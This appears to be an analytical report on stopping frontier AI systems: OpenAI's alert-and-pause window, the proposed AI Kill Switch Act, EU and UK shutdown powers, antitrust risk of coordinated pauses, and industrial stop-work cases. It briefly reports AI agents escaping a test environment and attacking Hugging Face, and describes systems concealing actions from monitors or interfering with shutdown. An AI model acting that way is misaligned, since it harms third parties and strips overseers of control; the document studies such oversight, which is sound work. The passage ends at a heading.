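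OpenAI published this rule on 18 August. *The AI Kill Switch Is Still a Human With 30 Minutes* (Goryachev, 2026) reports that OpenAI also described the window in its reply to 31 members of Congress who had asked about the July attack. It adds that OpenAI has not said how long it takes to stop an agent after the first alert. Casar (2026), who dates OpenAI's reply to 31 August, called it insufficient in his response.

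Suppose, for illustration, that one serious alert in 100 is real, a pause costs $1 million, and staff can clear 80 per cent of the false alarms within the half-hour. Checking before pausing then saves about $790,000 per alert on average, so it is worthwhile if a real incident would do less than about $79 million of extra damage during those 30 minutes. If the stop cost $50 million instead, as withdrawing a popular model might, checking would be worthwhile up to about $4 billion of extra damage. A principal therefore has reason to tolerate much more harm while it investigates if its stop is expensive.

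OpenAI's rule covers training, testing and internal use of its most capable models, but not customer products. Pausing a product whenever the half-hour ran out could interrupt service for millions of people over a false alarm. A developer could still apply the rule to a single customer's account, since suspending one account causes little disruption.

The rule matters most when staff are unsure. Casar writes that OpenAI's security systems flagged suspicious activity on 27 June and again on 5 July, and that the company let the tests continue both times. The attack on Hugging Face began on 11 July. Under the new rule, staff would have had to pause the activity after the first alarm, two weeks before the attack, unless they could prove the alarm was false. They might still have cleared it by mistake.

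OpenAI wants to remove the half-hour for severe cases. TNW's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026) reports that the company's final aim is a fully autonomous shutdown. Every false alarm would then cause an interruption. Based on the figures above, removing the half-hour is worth it for an agent that could do more than $79 million of damage in that time, but not for most others.

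### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the US House of Representatives on 23 July as H.R. 9917. The text Lieu published, dated 13 July, would require large developers to be able to stop a model from running, cut off users' access to it, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the model down. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order any of these actions after a "covered incident", but would first have to consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence.

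A covered incident would include unintended behaviour by an AI system that kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million of economic damage. The definition also covers a system that conceals its actions from monitors, interferes with a lawful shutdown or pursues a goal its developer did not intend, so an order could be issued before that much harm occurs. The bill excludes "red-teaming or other structured testing", so people could dispute whether it covers an event like the attack on Hugging Face, which began in a test but did its damage outside the test.

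The definition of a large developer also has a gap. It covers companies that earned at least $500 million from the technology in the previous calendar year, if developing the technology took more than $100 million of computing power. Read literally, this could exclude a new model. Fable 5 had earned nothing in 2025, so the law would not have covered it in June 2026 unless officials counted Anthropic's models together. New models bring in most of Anthropic's revenue, and their dangers are the least well known. The bill requires the secretary to revise the definitions every year, which would be a chance to close the gap.

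When writing the rules, the secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure, as well as milder measures such as slowing a model down, disabling one capability, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. But the bill does not require developers to keep a fallback ready. An emergency order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but that provision does not mention how the order would affect users. An official could therefore order a complete shutdown without first confirming that hospitals or power companies had something else to use.

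A developer would have 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but the request would not suspend the order. The secretary would then have five days to decide, and silence would count as a refusal. The developer could also ask a federal appeals court to review the order within 60 days. If a mistaken order took a model earning $50 million a day off the market, the developer could lose $250 million in sales during the secretary's five days, even if it asked for reconsideration at once.

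The penalty for defying an order would be up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing, compared with $2 million for other violations. Anthropic's revenue averaged about $180 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so a company might lose less by paying the fine than by withdrawing its most popular model. But the government could also ask a court to enforce the order. Few companies would openly defy a judge, so court enforcement is probably a stronger reason to obey than the fine.

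The text provides no compensation for developers or their customers, and it does not protect developers from lawsuits over harm that an ordered shutdown causes. A customer that loses a week's business would have to bear the loss or look for grounds to sue the company that obeyed the order. An order looks cheaper to the government than it is because the government does not pay for these losses.

In August, TNW judged that the bill would not advance in this Congress, and in early September it was still with the House Committee on Homeland Security. It will lapse unless both chambers pass it before the session ends in January 2027.

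### What an order costs the government that gives it

The Commerce Department did not have to pay for the lost use of Fable 5, but the suspension still hurt American interests. Foreign customers learned that the US government could cut them off from an American model on a Friday evening, and some may now keep a non-American supplier in reserve. The government also fell out with one of its leading AI companies. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the settlement "a fragile truce". A longer suspension would also have put the United States at a strategic disadvantage by holding back an American developer while Chinese developers continued.

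Since 2 August 2026, Article 93 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the European Commission to request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model from the European market. A provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. If Anthropic's revenue stayed at its third-quarter level for a full year, the maximum fine would be about $2 billion. Under the Kill Switch Act, a company would owe that much after defying an American order for 100 days.

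Most of the leading developers are American, so much of the lost revenue would fall outside the EU. European customers would lose the model while their competitors elsewhere kept it. A withdrawal would provoke a dispute with Washington. It would also do little against a danger that could reach Europe from a copy running in another country. The Commission can avoid some of these costs by accepting binding commitments from the provider instead. TNW writes that nobody outside knows whether the Commission has used any of these powers, because the AI Office, which enforces them, publishes nothing.

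A proposed amendment in Britain would give the government a power to shut down data centres. This could work quickly even if a developer refused to cooperate, but it is much harder to limit to one system. A data centre may hold the systems of many companies, including some that don't use AI, and a shutdown would stop their work too. British users could also still reach a model that ran on servers abroad. The power would therefore achieve the most relative to the disruption it caused when the dangerous system ran in Britain, in a building that held little else.

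## What legal risks come with stopping?

A customer that loses access to a model may sue the developer, and a shareholder who thinks a pause destroyed value may sue its directors. Neither has a strong case if the developer stopped on its own. The risk is much greater when rivals agree to stop together, because American antitrust law makes some agreements between competitors illegal regardless of the reasons for them.

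### Claims by customers

A training pause breaks no promise to customers, who pay for models that already exist. Withdrawing a model might break a promise, but the contract usually limits what the customer can recover. Companies that sell online software commonly reserve the right to suspend the service, exclude claims for lost business and cap damages at about a year's fees. Suppose a firm pays $120,000 a year for a model, goes without it for three weeks and loses $500,000 of its own sales. Under such terms it might get back about $7,000, the fees for those three weeks. Large customers can negotiate better terms, and a customer guaranteed access to a named model would have a stronger claim than one that bought access to whatever the developer offers. AI developers have no equivalent of the liability shields that protect some grid operators when they cut off power, but their contracts provide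 much of the same protection.

Small print gives a developer less protection against claims about its advertising. NDTV's *Anthropic Must Face Lawsuit Over Claude Subscription Marketing* reports that a federal magistrate judge allowed two subscribers to sue Anthropic for deceptive advertising, negligent misrepresentation and breach of contract. They had bought plans that promised "5x or 20x more usage" and say that weekly caps gave them less. Anthropic pointed to explanations on its website, but the judge found them too far removed from the main sales pages to end the case at that stage. A developer that advertises uninterrupted access to its best model could face a similar claim after withdrawing it, although this case did not involve stopping a model.

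A developer that stops because the government ordered it to can usually defend itself by arguing that the law prevented it from supplying the service. Fable 5 was an awkward case because an American customer could argue that the order had not required Anthropic to cut off that customer, and Anthropic would reply that it had no other way to comply.

### Claims by investors

American companies have no general duty to publish bad news as soon as they have it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), the Supreme Court held that silence alone does not support a claim under the main rule against securities fraud. Investors have to show that the silence made something the company said misleading, and that the company knew this or was reckless. A developer that quietly postpones a training run is therefore fairly safe from such a claim, but it takes on more risk if an executive then tells analysts that the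 next model is on schedule.

The rules are stricter for a company selling shares to the public. If its prospectus leaves out an important fact that it had to include, buyers can recover their losses from the company even if the omission was an honest mistake. Anthropic disclosed its training delay in its prospectus. If it had hidden the delay, an investor who bought in the offering at $83 and sold at the November low of $73.85 could have claimed up to $9.15 a share. If every buyer had done the same, the claims could have totaled about $9 billion, though Anthropic could have reduced that sum by proving that the price fell for other reasons. Even so, securities law gives a developer a strong reason to announce a pause and hardly any reason not to pause.

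SpaceX, which owns the AI developer SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), has tried to limit such claims. The terms of its share offering send shareholder disputes to arbitration and a Texas business court, and ban investor class actions, according to Law360's *SpaceX May Not Escape Shareholder Suits' Orbit So Easily*. Lawyers expect investors to challenge those terms.

### What directors owe shareholders

The business judgment rule gives directors a strong defence against a lawsuit over a pause. Courts in Delaware, the legal home of most large American companies, presume that directors made a business decision on adequate information, in good faith and in the honest belief that it served the company. The court will not second-guess the decision unless a shareholder rebuts that presumption, for instance by showing that the directors stood to gain personally. A board that reads its engineers' report of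 a fault, discusses it and votes for an eight-week pause has this protection even if the fault turns out not to exist and a rival takes its customers.

The business judgment rule protects only directors who inform themselves. In *Smith v. Van Gorkom* (1985), Delaware's Supreme Court found directors liable for approving the sale of their company at a two-hour meeting without reading the agreement. The state legislature soon allowed companies to exempt directors from paying damages for such carelessness, so even a hasty pause is unlikely to cost a director money.

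The directors of an ordinary company must ultimately act for its shareholders. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against directors of Craigslist, the classified-advertising site, who had openly put its community service ahead of shareholder value. The board of Alphabet, Google's parent company, would therefore be wise to justify a pause by the company's long-term interests. This is easy if the danger includes lawsuits and the loss of customers.

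Anthropic and the company that runs OpenAI's business are Delaware public benefit corporations. Their directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of the people the company's conduct affects and a public benefit named in its charter. They can therefore say openly that they stopped a model to protect the public. They don't have to put the public first, though, and only shareholders can sue to enforce the duty. In a listed company, those shareholders need 2 per cent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. At the closing price on 30 November, that was about 18,800 Anthropic shares, which many investment funds could easily hold. OpenAI's directors have even more freedom to stop, because when the company restructured in October 2025, it agreed with the attorneys general of Delaware and California that its directors would consider only its mission,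 and not shareholders' returns, when deciding on safety and security.

*AI Pacing Agreements*, by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists many risks for developers that slow down together, including fiduciary duties, which directors owe to the company and its shareholders. Lawyers advising clients have reason to mention every risk, however remote. A suit over one carefully considered pause would very probably fail, so this risk is mostly perceived. Shareholders can put much more pressure on a board by selling their shares or voting the directors out than by suing.

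### Why agreeing to stop is different

Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors by the rule of reason, weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. They treat a few kinds as illegal per se, meaning that proof of the agreement is enough and no justification counts. For example, two bakers who agree on the price of bread can't defend themselves by showing that the higher price paid for better flour.

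Courts usually treat agreements between competitors to restrict output as illegal per se, because competitors who agree to supply less can charge more. In *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026), the legal researcher Nicholas Felstead argues that a coordinated pause would be such an agreement, since direct competitors would be agreeing not to develop and release products. He cites *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), a dispute over televised college football. The Supreme Court described output limits as ordinarily illegal per se, but it applied the rule of reason because sports teams can't offer a competition without agreeing on some rules. AI developers would struggle to use this exception, since each can sell its models without any agreement with the others.

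The government has also challenged agreements to slow research. In 1969 the Justice Department accused American carmakers of conspiring for years to hold back the development of pollution controls. The carmakers settled by promising not to restrain such work. A judge might have more sympathy for AI developers, because they would be delaying a technology they considered dangerous rather than one that would have protected the public. But their agreement would also restrict innovation.

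Safety has failed as an antitrust defence before. The National Society of Professional Engineers banned its members from competing on price, arguing that competitive bidding would lead to cheap, dangerous work. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected the argument as "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". By passing the Act, Congress had already decided that competition was good for the public, and an industry could not ask a court to decide otherwise. Felstead concludes that safety might not be a successful defence for an AI pause, even under the rule of reason.

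A court could distinguish a pause from the engineers' ban, which applied to every project, safe or not, because developers could limit a pause to models that had failed a test. Felstead adds that a court might be more lenient because the possible harm from AI is catastrophic and would fall mainly on people who never bought anything from the developers. But he thinks a company's lawyers will worry less about who would eventually win than about years of litigation with treble damages (three times the loss that the plaintiffs prove) at stake.

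### How coordinated pausing would work

The most detailed proposal for such an agreement is *Coordinated pausing*, which Alaga and Schuett wrote in 2023 at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation. It proposes what developers should do when a test finds that a model is dangerous. They cite a survey of 51 experts, 93 per cent of whom thought a laboratory should pause development if it detected sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

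The scheme begins with tests for abilities such as finding software flaws, manipulating people or helping to develop biological weapons. If a model fails, its developer stops training it and does not release it. The developer also stops work on similar models, restricts access to any that are already on sale, and publishes no related research.

Other developers then learn of the result from the developer itself, a public announcement or a third party such as an auditor, and pause their own similar models. During the pause, the developer isolates the model that failed, guards it against theft, investigates the cause of the failure and adds safeguards. Work resumes only when the model reaches a safety threshold, which Alaga and Schuett suggest could be higher than the one that triggered the pause. Each developer might decide for itself when to resume, or the developers might vote or let a third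 party decide. A vote would raise antitrust concerns, because competitors would be choosing together when to bring products back to market.

Alaga and Schuett leave open how similar a model must be to one that failed a test for it to be stopped too. If one failed test stopped every large model in the industry, customers would lose far more than if it stopped only models trained in the same way as the one that failed, and the agreement would be harder to defend legally as a narrow safety measure.

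They describe four versions of the scheme, and the antitrust risk differs greatly between them.

| Version | What makes developers pause | Who checks | Antitrust risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Nobody, apart from whistleblowers | Low, if each decides alone |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between developers | The other developers | High, possibly illegal per se |
| Mutual auditor | Each developer's contract with the same auditor | The auditor | Uncertain |
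| Required by law | Legislation | A regulator | Very low |

In the voluntary version, developers publish their test results and pause under public pressure. They make no agreement, so a court would have little to condemn. Alaga and Schuett like this version least, because nothing stops a developer from ignoring the pressure or designing tests that its models will pass. They also suggest that developers might publish soft commitments to pause whenever any frontier model fails. If several developers made matching promises, each depending on competitors' test results, those promises would begin to look like an agreement.

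A pausing agreement would commit the developers to pausing and penalise any that didn't, which makes it the easiest version for plaintiffs to attack. As a variation, Alaga and Schuett suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, could make pausing a condition of membership. They expect this to avoid the antitrust problem, though they note that they are not antitrust experts. They seem too optimistic, since the engineers' ban on price competition was also a rule that an association imposed on its members.

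Their favourite version is a mutual auditor, which signs a separate contract with each developer, tests the models, announces a pause and decides when it ends. Felstead finds this more defensible than a direct agreement but sees a weakness, because one firm's failed test still reduces another firm's output. Courts can also find a conspiracy among companies that deal only with a common partner. In 2015 a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Apple had organised a price-fixing conspiracy among five book publishers, each of which had a separate contract with it. An auditor would be in a better position than Apple, because it would not profit from the restriction and would have its own technical reasons for each decision.

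Felstead writes that a law requiring developers to stop when a model crossed a set threshold would largely remove the antitrust problem, because obeying a legal duty is not a conspiracy. Developers can also lobby together for such a law, since American courts protect joint petitions to the government. But nothing suggests that Congress is about to pass one.

### The features that make a pause believable

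Commitments, notices and inspections can give a developer the confidence in its rivals that an assurance game requires. Felstead's central point is that these same features would help a plaintiff prove that an illegal agreement existed and what its terms were. For example, a contract with penalties for resuming early reassures every developer that signs it, but it would also be the plaintiffs' best evidence.

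A public offer still carries some risk, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that invites a rival to collude, even if the rival never accepts. It did so in 2006 against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupons, over comments its chief executive made on a call with investors. Anthropic's pledge to slow down if its rivals verifiably did so is easier to defend, because it was part of a public argument about policy. But a company that pauses first and says it will resume on a set date unless its rivals join has made them a fairly specific offer. Announcing a pause with no conditions about competitors is legally safest, but it also gives them the least reason to follow.

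An outside evaluator could publicly verify a pause without any promise between developers. Publicly disclosing past events generally causes fewer antitrust problems than privately sharing future plans with competitors. Rivals would know who had stopped but not for how long, so joining would still be risky for each of them.

### The lawsuit of September 2026

On 18 September 2026, six days after Dario Amodei called for the industry to slow down, four people sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in federal court in Northern California. The plaintiffs pay for Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok and want to represent other paying subscribers nationwide. They claim that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and so reduced the value of their subscriptions.

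Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the plaintiffs built their complaint from the companies' public statements. The main evidence is Amodei's essay of 12 September and the favourable replies that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, made the same day. Huamani (2026) adds in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace the coordination back to the employees' statement of July. The employees were appealing to the US government, so their statement is weak evidence of a private deal between companies.

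The plaintiffs complain that the companies took a "shortcut" by agreeing to slow down together. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI could "kill us all" if profit-seeking companies controlled its safety through private agreements. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down on its own, and Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that they also accept the companies' right to ask for regulation or an antitrust exemption. The dispute is therefore about who may decide to slow AI down. According to CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*, the plaintiffs say competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers.

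The plaintiffs still have to show that there was an agreement. Since *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), plaintiffs have needed to allege facts that suggest one, and similar behaviour by competitors is not enough. Musk's reply, "Dario is right", doesn't commit SpaceXAI to anything. Altman did pledge to match Anthropic's promise to admit embedded evaluators, but admitting an evaluator doesn't reduce output. The companies also kept releasing models, so the plaintiffs may find it hard to identify a product they would have received sooner without the alleged agreement.

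A weak case can still be expensive. Collins (2026) points out in his course notes on antitrust litigation that total damages can be enormous even when each member of a class has lost very little. Suppose 30 million subscribers pay $20 a month, and a slowdown makes six months of service worth 5 per cent less. Each subscriber loses $6, but the total damages, once trebled, are $540 million. A plaintiff can collect the whole amount from any one conspirator, and under a 1981 Supreme Court decision that company can't make the others pay their share.

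SpaceXAI tried to separate itself from the case and have an arbitrator hear the claims against it. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*), and by 16 November the judge had refused to separate the company (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action*). The ruling was procedural and did not settle whether the companies had agreed to anything. While the case continues, a developer that pauses soon after a rival risks giving the plaintiffs new evidence, even if it decided alone.

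### The request for a waiver

Amodei wrote in his September essay that the government did not have to take part in discussions between the laboratories, but would need to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for an exemption before starting work. Both statements are now evidence in the lawsuit. Plaintiffs can present Amodei's as an admission that coordination would be illegal, while Anthropic can present it as proof that the company wanted permission first.

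Koenig (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and federal regulators for something broader, an exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, called the request "moat-digging" because he suspected the companies wanted protection from new competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose a way to structure safety talks without an exemption.

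Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more welcoming, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. He thought existing law could accommodate safety work and said any frontier laboratory with a concern "would get a meeting". A company can also ask the department for a business review, in which officials say whether they intend to challenge a planned arrangement. The department was reportedly considering new guidance and had already opened a public inquiry with the FTC into collaboration between competitors. But on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether existing law was enough or developers needed clearer guidance.

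In 2014 the two agencies stated that companies could generally share technical information about cyberattacks without breaking antitrust law. On that basis, OpenAI could tell Google how its agents had escaped a test environment, but the statement does not clearly cover a conversation about when each company will restart training. Holland & Knight says the National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives only partial protection. The Act reduces antitrust liability for joint research, and an agreement to stop research does not fit it well. Evan Miller, a lawyer at Vinson & Elkins, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the debate about a waiver suggests. That is probably true of sharing test methods and warnings, but less clear for a joint halt.

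Even if the Justice Department promised not to sue over a pause, customers and state attorneys general still could. The September plaintiffs are private citizens, so an official waiver of the kind Amodei requested might have done little to stop them. Developers would need an Act of Congress to be safe from such suits.

### The position in Europe

An American exemption would not protect developers in the European Union. Article 101 of the EU's founding treaty prohibits agreements that restrict competition, and names limits on "technical development" as an example. The Commission can also act without proof of a formal agreement. Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026) reports that a senior EU official said in March that coordinated behaviour or an exchange of information can be enough. He was discussing pricing software, but the treaty applies the same rule to other kinds of coordination.

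The closest precedent again comes from the car industry. In 2021 the Commission fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler escaped a fine because it had revealed the cartel. It was the Commission's first cartel decision based only on restricting technical development, with no price-fixing.

Companies can defend an agreement in Europe if it promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts no more than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. A pause limited to models that fail a test might meet the first three conditions. An agreement among all the leading developers would have trouble meeting the fourth. The maximum fine is 10 per cent of worldwide turnover, or about $6.7 billion for Anthropic if its revenue stayed at its third-quarter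 level for a year.

### Liability for carrying on

A developer can also be sued for keeping a dangerous model running. If the model injures people or damages property, the victims can claim that the company failed to take reasonable care. Their best evidence may be the company's own records, such as an engineer's recommendation to stop that leadership rejected. A jury that believes the company knowingly ignored a danger may also award punitive damages.

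Directors also face more legal risk when they ignore a danger than when they respond to it. The business judgment rule protects decisions, so it doesn't cover a board that never considered the danger. After two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed and killed 346 people, shareholders accused the directors of having no proper system for monitoring safety and of failing to treat the first crash as a warning. A Delaware court allowed the claim to proceed in 2021, and the parties settled for $237.5 million. Such claims are hard to prove, but directors who order a careful pause face no comparable threat.

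Developers may still fear claims from customers who lose a model more than claims from victims of a model left in use, because the customers' claims are more immediate. Customers know on the first day that they have lost the model, and can prove what they paid. Victims have to show that the model caused their loss and that stopping it would have prevented that loss. This may be almost impossible if an attacker used several models.

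These risks also change how likely harm must be to justify a stop. In the earlier hypothetical, the developer would bear a tenth of a $50 billion loss, and a $500 million stop would prevent half the loss. The stop was justified if the probability of harm was at least 20 per cent. Refunds and legal fees of $50 million would raise that threshold to 22 per cent. If the developer stopped by agreement with a rival and faced a 10 per cent chance of paying $5 billion in antitrust damages, the threshold would be 40 per cent, excluding those fees. An agreement could also lower the threshold by protecting the developer's competitive position, a benefit the example leaves out. If stronger liability let victims recover twice as much from the developer, the threshold for the agreed stop would fall from 40 to 20 per cent, even with the same antitrust risk.

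## When do workers and operators use their emergency-stop rights?

Directors and regulators are rarely present when a machine starts to fail. The workers who are present may have stop-work authority, a recognised right to halt an operation they believe is unsafe. A worker who uses it risks angering a supervisor or getting a reputation for false alarms, while the employer loses production. One of these harms can be much larger than the other, and the five cases below suggest that the risk to the worker often matters more.

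| Case | Who could stop | Cost to the organisation | What protected the person | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota assembly lines | Any worker on the line | Usually none; about one car for each minute of a halt | Managers who expect calls for help | Thousands of calls, few halts |
| Platforms connected to Piper Alpha, 1988 | Each platform's manager | Lost oil production, possibly for days | No rehearsed rule for a fire on a neighbouring platform | Both kept pumping |
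| North American blackout, 2003 | Control-room operators in Ohio | Power cuts around Cleveland and Akron | Uncertain protection from lawsuits | Nobody cut the power in time |
| Chevron's Richmond refinery, 2012 | Any employee, on paper | Closure of the unit that processes crude oil | A company policy | The unit ran until a pipe was failing |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | A control-centre supervisor | Six days without the pipeline | Training, and the chief executive's support afterwards | The whole line stopped in just over an hour |

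### A cord that rarely stops the line

Toyota's workers call for help by pulling an andon cord, which sounds an alarm and turns on a yellow light. According to Lean Blog (2026), which follows Jeffrey Liker and David Meier's *The Toyota Way Fieldbook*, the line keeps moving until it reaches a fixed position, the end of one complete work cycle. This gives a team leader between 5 and 30 seconds to respond. If the leader helps solve the problem in time and pulls the cord again, the light turns green and the line doesn't stop. Otherwise, the line stops at the fixed position.

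Lean Blog's *What Toyota's 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026) gives Toyota's reasons for the delay before the line stops. The delay gives the supervisor time to resolve the problem, which avoids most stops, and it keeps the workstations in step if the line does halt. A worker interrupted after fitting two of four bolts might forget which two, so stopping only between jobs makes the line easier to restart.

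Workers at Toyota's Kentucky plant pulled the cord 5,000 times a day, according to Gemba Academy, a training company that took the figure from Toyota's virtual tour of the plant. The plant was building 2,000 vehicles a day, so workers averaged 2.5 pulls per vehicle. Gemba Academy had no figure for how many pulls halted a line, but it must have been far fewer than 5,000. At 55 seconds per vehicle, a day's production took about 31 hours of running time, spread over more than one line. If every pull had halted a line for 22 seconds, the halts would have added about another 31 hours.

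Lean Blog's *What Is an Andon Cord?* (2012) cites a lower count of 2,000 pulls a week at one Toyota plant, from a 2007 BBC report. This count and the higher one may come from different years or ways of counting, so neither is very reliable. But the BBC also reported that workers at Ford's new truck plant in Dearborn, Michigan, pulled their cord about twice a week, and different ways of counting can hardly explain a gap of a thousand to one.

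Lean Blog (2007) relays Liker's account that Ford, besides copying the cord, worked with former Toyota staff for a couple of years before the plant opened and trained team leaders to answer the calls. The passage it quotes attributes the difference to "generations of mistrust between shop-floor workers and managers". Part of the gap may also exist because Ford's workers had fewer problems or asked for help in another way. Taiichi Ohno, who developed Toyota's production system, thought that a line that never stopped was either extremely good or extremely bad.

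If Ford's workers held back mainly because of mistrust, they did so even though pulling the cord would have cost the company almost nothing. They may have feared that a manager would blame them for the fault or the delay. Reducing what a stop costs the organisation does little for a worker who expects to be blamed for it.

### A leak that forty people watched

Chevron's company-wide policy gave every individual the responsibility and authority to stop unsafe work. On 6 August 2012, at 3.50 pm, an operator at its refinery in Richmond, California, found a puddle under a pipe that carried hot oil from the crude unit, where refining begins. The pipe was leaking about 40 drops a minute. No valve could isolate it, so the only sure way to stop the leak was to shut down the unit.

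The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Pipe Rupture and Fire* (2015) reconstructs the next two hours and 40 minutes. About 40 employees came to the scene over that time. Inspectors told the group that, according to recent measurements, the pipe wall was thick enough to last until 2016. Nobody had measured the section that was about to fail. The group concluded that something had damaged the pipe at one spot, and decided to strip off the insulation to look for the hole before choosing between a repair and a shutdown.

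Firefighters pulled at the insulation with a hooked pole, and the pipe moved. Contractors then built a scaffold so that two firefighters could cut the insulation away by hand. White vapour came out as they worked, and the oil-soaked insulation caught fire a few feet from them. Their colleagues put out the fire and used the hoses to knock off more insulation. By then oil was spraying from the pipe. Several managers decided to shut the unit down, which takes hours, but the pipe soon burst.

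The vapour engulfed 19 employees and ignited about two minutes after the release. All of them survived, and six people had minor injuries. In the following weeks, some 15,000 people from the surrounding area sought medical treatment, mostly for complaints such as breathing problems and sore throats.

Some employees recommended a shutdown, but none formally used their stop-work authority. One told investigators that after giving his opinion he "walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another asked whether the crew should stop and think again, but a manager answered that this was an emergency and the job had to be done at once. The employee gave up because he did not want "any flack for stopping the job myself".

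Shutting down the crude unit would have been expensive, since the rest of the refinery depends on it. But the workers the Board quotes talk about rank and urgency rather than money. They faced something like the volunteer's dilemma, with dozens of colleagues who could also have stopped the job and several managers whose role was to decide. Giving advice was an easy compromise because it let a worker speak up while somebody else answered for the result.

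Some firefighters also misjudged the danger. They believed the oil was at about 130°F, but it was at almost 640°F, hot enough to ignite on contact with air. The Board thinks some of them would probably have objected if they had known, and it would have been easy to tell them.

Employees at Richmond did use their authority when, for example, a colleague skipped a step in a procedure or wore the wrong protective equipment. These violations are easy to recognize, and stopping them interrupts only one task. A leak is more ambiguous, and stopping the leak would have meant shutting down a whole unit. It is unclear from this case whether employees avoided such stops more because of the expense or because they were harder to justify.

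They also had a discouraging precedent. In April 2010, operators had reported a leaking pipe full of hot jet fuel and said they were seriously concerned about keeping that unit running. The unit ran for two more days, until the leak became much worse.

After the fire, Chevron wrote a protocol under which a similar leak would require a shutdown. The Board prefers this to relying on individual courage, because people at the scene then only have to check whether the leak meets the criteria. Setting the criteria in advance also lets the company decide before it is under pressure to finish a job. The Board had noted after a fatal refinery fire in 1999 that once a job has begun, idle contractors and equipment cost money and add to that pressure.

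California later made this idea law. Since 2017, its refinery rules have required that every employee have the authority to refuse a dangerous task, and that the qualified operator in charge of a unit have the authority to shut down a process. Other employees have the right to recommend a shutdown. The rules therefore specify who must act on such a recommendation, which was unclear at Richmond that afternoon.

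### How often people speak up

Chevron had evidence of the problem before the fire. In a 2008 survey at the refinery, 95 per cent of operators and mechanics thought they should stop unsafe work by anyone at any time, but only 68 per cent said they would. By 2010 the share who thought stopping work could get a person into trouble had risen from 7 to 12 per cent.

The Board also reports that the share of managers and engineers who would stop anyone working unsafely fell from 77 to 64 per cent. It calls this fall statistically significant, but only 47 managers and engineers answered in 2008. A standard test that allows for chance in both surveys gives a probability of about one in nine for a gap this large if there had been no real change. The same test gives about one in 60 for the increase in operators' fear of trouble, so chance is a much less likely explanation for that result.

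The RAD Group, a consultancy that sells safety training, surveyed 2,600 workers, most of them in oil and gas services. The Board cites the survey's finding that workers intervened in only 39 per cent of the unsafe acts they saw. Their main reasons for staying silent were that the other person might become angry or defensive, and that speaking up would not work.

A management researcher's article published by the World Economic Forum (2022) gives a similar figure for workplaces in general. His online survey suggests that workers confront their superiors about illegal, unethical or otherwise inappropriate behaviour about a third of the time. They raise operational problems only slightly more often, and they confront colleagues with no power over them about as often as they confront superiors. Fear of the boss therefore can't be the only reason workers stay silent; they also avoid awkwardness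 with their equals.

These figures are self-reported, and most people probably remember speaking up better than keeping quiet. They are also a poor guide to what a group will do. If five uneasy workers each had a 39 per cent chance of intervening and decided independently, all five would stay silent only about 8 per cent of the time. But the workers at Richmond were watching one another and the same managers, so one person's silence made the next person's more likely.

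SHRM, an association for personnel managers, reports that workers hold back from stopping a job because they are new to the job or the crew, feel intimidated, or hear from colleagues that the work has always been done this way. A safety manager it interviewed wants no negative consequences for anyone who stops a job. Safety+Health's *Stop-work authority* recommends that employers thank the worker and investigate the hazard, and mentions a survey in which many employees feared retaliation.

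An employer can promise not to dismiss anyone for a needless stop, but it can't easily prevent a crew from resenting the person who made them work late. American law does little about such resentment. The federal rule protects a worker who refuses a task out of a reasonable fear of death or serious injury when there is no time to call an inspector, but it doesn't give that worker the power to shut down the plant.

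### Pumping towards a burning platform

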